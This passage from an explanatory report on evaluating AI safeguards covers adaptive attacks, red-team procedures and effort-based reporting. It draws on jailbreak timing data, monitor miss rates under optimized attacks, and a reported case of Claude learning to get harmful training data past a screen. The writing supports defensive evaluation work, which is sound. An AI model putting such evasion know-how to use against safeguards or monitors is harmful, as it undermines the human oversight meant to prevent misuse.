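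A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an older defense. The attacks that worked were simpler than the developers' own and needed only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defenses. The researchers selected the defenses to cover a variety of ideas, so the results don't show what share of all published defenses fail. But they made the selection before testing and reported every result.

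When developers test their own defense, they normally fix any weakness they find before publishing, so the attacks in the paper tend to be ones the defense survives.

Later work on the safeguards of language models, including a study by Nasr and colleagues (October 2025), found the same pattern.

### Setting up the test

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommend that developers begin by writing down what a safeguard has to prevent and whom it has to stop. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out the testing itself for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Together with the lessons from image classifiers, their advice gives a procedure with six steps:

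1. State what the safeguard must prevent, who might attack it, and what those attackers know and can afford.
2. Give the red team at least as much information as such an attacker could get, including the safeguard's design, and tell it how well each attempt did.
3. Fix the budget in advance, in hours, money or attempts.
4. Include skilled people who have a reason to succeed.
5. Run the same attacks on the system without the safeguard.
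6. Record how much each attacker achieved and how long it took.

Order matters in the second step because Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete. If the developer changes the defense in response, the old result no longer applies and the red team has to try again with knowledge of the new version. Clymer and colleagues therefore bar their imaginary company from training the safeguard on the red team's attempts, beyond the routine patching it would do in normal use. Otherwise the safeguard could become good at stopping this red team in particular, much as a program can adapt to a reused test set.

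Clymer and colleagues give their red-teamers more feedback than a safeguard in use should reveal. The red-teamers can submit an answer every five minutes and see its score each time. They can also take the harmful requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real attacker would need particular answers at particular stages.

Red-teamers may have reasons not to try very hard. An employee with shares in the company might not want to delay a product, and anyone can get bored after weeks of failure. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with no stake in the company, paying them a bonus for getting past the safeguard, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. They also suggest a public competition that pays only for success, which brings in people with different ideas. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or review it.

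Some safeguards slow down their own testing. If the company bans an account after several suspicious requests, red-teamers will spend much of their time opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open, telling the red-teamer when a ban would have happened, and adding the time needed to get around it to that person's total. A separate team would measure that time.

Skilled people matter because someone has to find where a particular defense is weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automatic procedure could do this. Automated attackers have become much stronger since then, so evaluators now have reason to use them alongside skilled people. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that Claude learned to get harmful training data past a screen when they allowed it repeated attempts.

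### Checking that the attack works

A red team's failures are good evidence for a safeguard only if the team can complete the tasks with the safeguard switched off. If it fails all 50 tasks with the safeguard on and completes only two with it off, the test has shown almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues build this comparison into the scoring by giving an answer 1 if it is as helpful as one from the unprotected assistant and 0 if it is no help at all.

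For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of flaws in the attack itself. One is that it gets no better when the attacker may change the picture more. Another is that it sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. A third is that an attacker who can see inside the classifier does worse than one who can't.

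According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, other researchers then commonly treated a defense as sound if it showed none of the five signs on this list. They point out that the signs don't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had warned, so a defense can show none of them and still fail against an attack designed for it.

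When a test includes several attacks, the tester should count a case as a failure if any of them succeeds on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on three pictures out of ten, and another fools it on three others. A paper might report the classifier's accuracy against each attack alone, which is 70%, but its accuracy against an attacker who can use either is 40%.

The evaluator also has to try honest requests, because a filter that blocks everything will pass any red-team test. Similarly, a test of a debate protocol would need debaters who defend true answers as well as debaters who defend false ones.

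### Reporting effort as well as success

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the attackers tried. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the measured miss rate of one monitor ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they had optimized the attacks. Two invented safeguards show how this can mislead a buyer:

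| Harmful requests fulfilled after | 1 hour | 10 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| Safeguard B | 10% | 12% | 15% |

A looks better in a one-hour test, but B does in a one-week test. Someone who sees both curves can choose based on how long the likely attackers would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues would draw a curve like this for each red team member and then combine them.

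Measuring the effort an attack takes can also distinguish between safeguards that all eventually fail, which a pass-or-fail test would group together. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the AI Security Institute says that it got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. For two of these systems, released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one and over seven hours to get past those of the other.

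Each of these times applies to one system and one kind of request. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for requests in one heavily protected category and about ten minutes for others. Across providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A developer can't assume that a more capable model is better protected. In the institute's data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

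Clymer and colleagues turn effort into risk by adding the time it takes to evade the safeguard to the time the attacker's project would have taken anyway. Suppose a project needs 60 answers from the assistant, and the attacker can use two a day. The project takes 30 days without a safeguard, or 75 if evading the safeguard adds 45 days in total. If 60% of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only 20% for 75, the safeguard stops two-thirds of those who would have finished, even though the red team eventually got every answer it wanted.

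This benefit can disappear as soon as somebody publishes a working method, because later attackers don't have to find it again. The ten-minute result in the institute's report came from a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour result required a new discovery. If that discovery became public and the weakness wasn't fixed, breaking the second system might also take only minutes.

The first success also comes sooner when there are more attackers. If one expert needs seven hours on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, ten experts working separately will have their first success after about 42 minutes on average. A popular AI system may have far more than ten attackers.

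Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and to search the internet for new methods, as an attacker would. They also simulate a sudden leak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the company's limit, so a company that responds within one month would act in time. They acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow for harms that take only a few days to cause.

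### Is full knowledge too harsh?

Real attackers seldom have access to the safeguard's design. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), which proposes a defense for image classifiers, argues that adapting to it would take a lot of effort in practice because an attacker would first have to work out what the defense does. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) considers whether defenses that fail against a fully informed attacker might still work against a weaker one.

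Developers might keep a safeguard's design secret, but secrecy then becomes part of the safeguard, and someone has to show that it will last. Employees leave, and attackers can learn about a design from its replies. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should at least tell the attacker the classifier's architecture and how its developers trained it, and let the attacker query it. In their own tests, the attacker knew everything except the random numbers the defense would draw. Interactive proofs make the same exception for the verifier's next challenge. The exception makes sense because a defense can draw new random numbers for every picture, but its developers can't easily replace a leaked design.

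The harshness of the test doesn't explain all the failures either. In the 2018 study, one method for detecting altered pictures missed some from an attacker who didn't know the detector existed.

Tests with less informed attackers are still useful. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about safeguards for Google's Gemini models, uses attacks that ignore the defense as a baseline, then tests attacks that account for it. If a safeguard does well in the first test and badly in the second, its developer learns how much it depends on secrecy. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* made such a comparison. One version of its defense kept 81% accuracy against ordinary attacks and 57% against adapted ones, while a second version lost only about two percentage points. However, the developers devised the adapted attacks themselves and allowed them only 100 queries, so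 the second version may have done well partly because the test was weak.

It is harder to decide how much effort the test should allow. Athalye and colleagues say it is not meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. But the amount of effort can still matter, because ten seconds deters nobody, whereas months of work may deter a novice. Clymer and colleagues base their limits on the attackers they have in mind, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Such limits are part of the claim, so reporting the result as if it also covered a well-funded team of experts would be misleading.

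Clymer and colleagues accept part of the objection. If every assumption favors the attacker, the test may find serious risk where there is little, and they warn that such results amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Passing a very harsh test is strong evidence that a safeguard works, but a safeguard that fails may still stop the people it was meant for, and the developer then needs a more realistic test to find out.

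### What a failed red team leaves open

One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful red-team exercise shows only that certain people, with certain information and a certain budget, didn't find a way through. That result is stronger evidence for the safeguard if the team is good at finding weaknesses. An evaluator can test the team's skill by planting weaknesses for it to find, but these, like the planted objectives in the auditing games, may not resemble real ones.

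The result also goes out of date. In 2025 the institute reported that AI models still struggled with practice networks that required a long series of successful steps. A year later, two OpenAI models beat the hardest such network the institute had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). A safeguard that withstood every automated attacker in 2025 has therefore not been tested against one that strong.

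A soundness proof, like the one for the sum-check protocol, gives a bound on an attacker's chance of success that doesn't depend on which attackers have tried. Red-teaming can't establish such a bound for a safeguard with too many possible attacks to list, because the testers would have to rule out strategies that nobody has thought of.

But a proof covers only the situation it describes. Some defenses for image classifiers come with a mathematical certificate that typically guarantees no change below a certain size will alter the label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have found adaptive attacks on certified defenses too. An attacker can fool the classifier even when the certificate is correct, for instance by making a change that is large by the certificate's measure but hard for a person to see.

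Someone who relies on a proof can therefore have the red team test its assumptions. For the rewinding protocol, the red team would look for memory that survives the rewind. For the spot checks on robust computations, it would look for inputs on which a few wrong human answers change the result. Either search can miss a violated assumption for the same reasons that any other red-team test can fail, so the proof's guarantee is only as reliable as the search.
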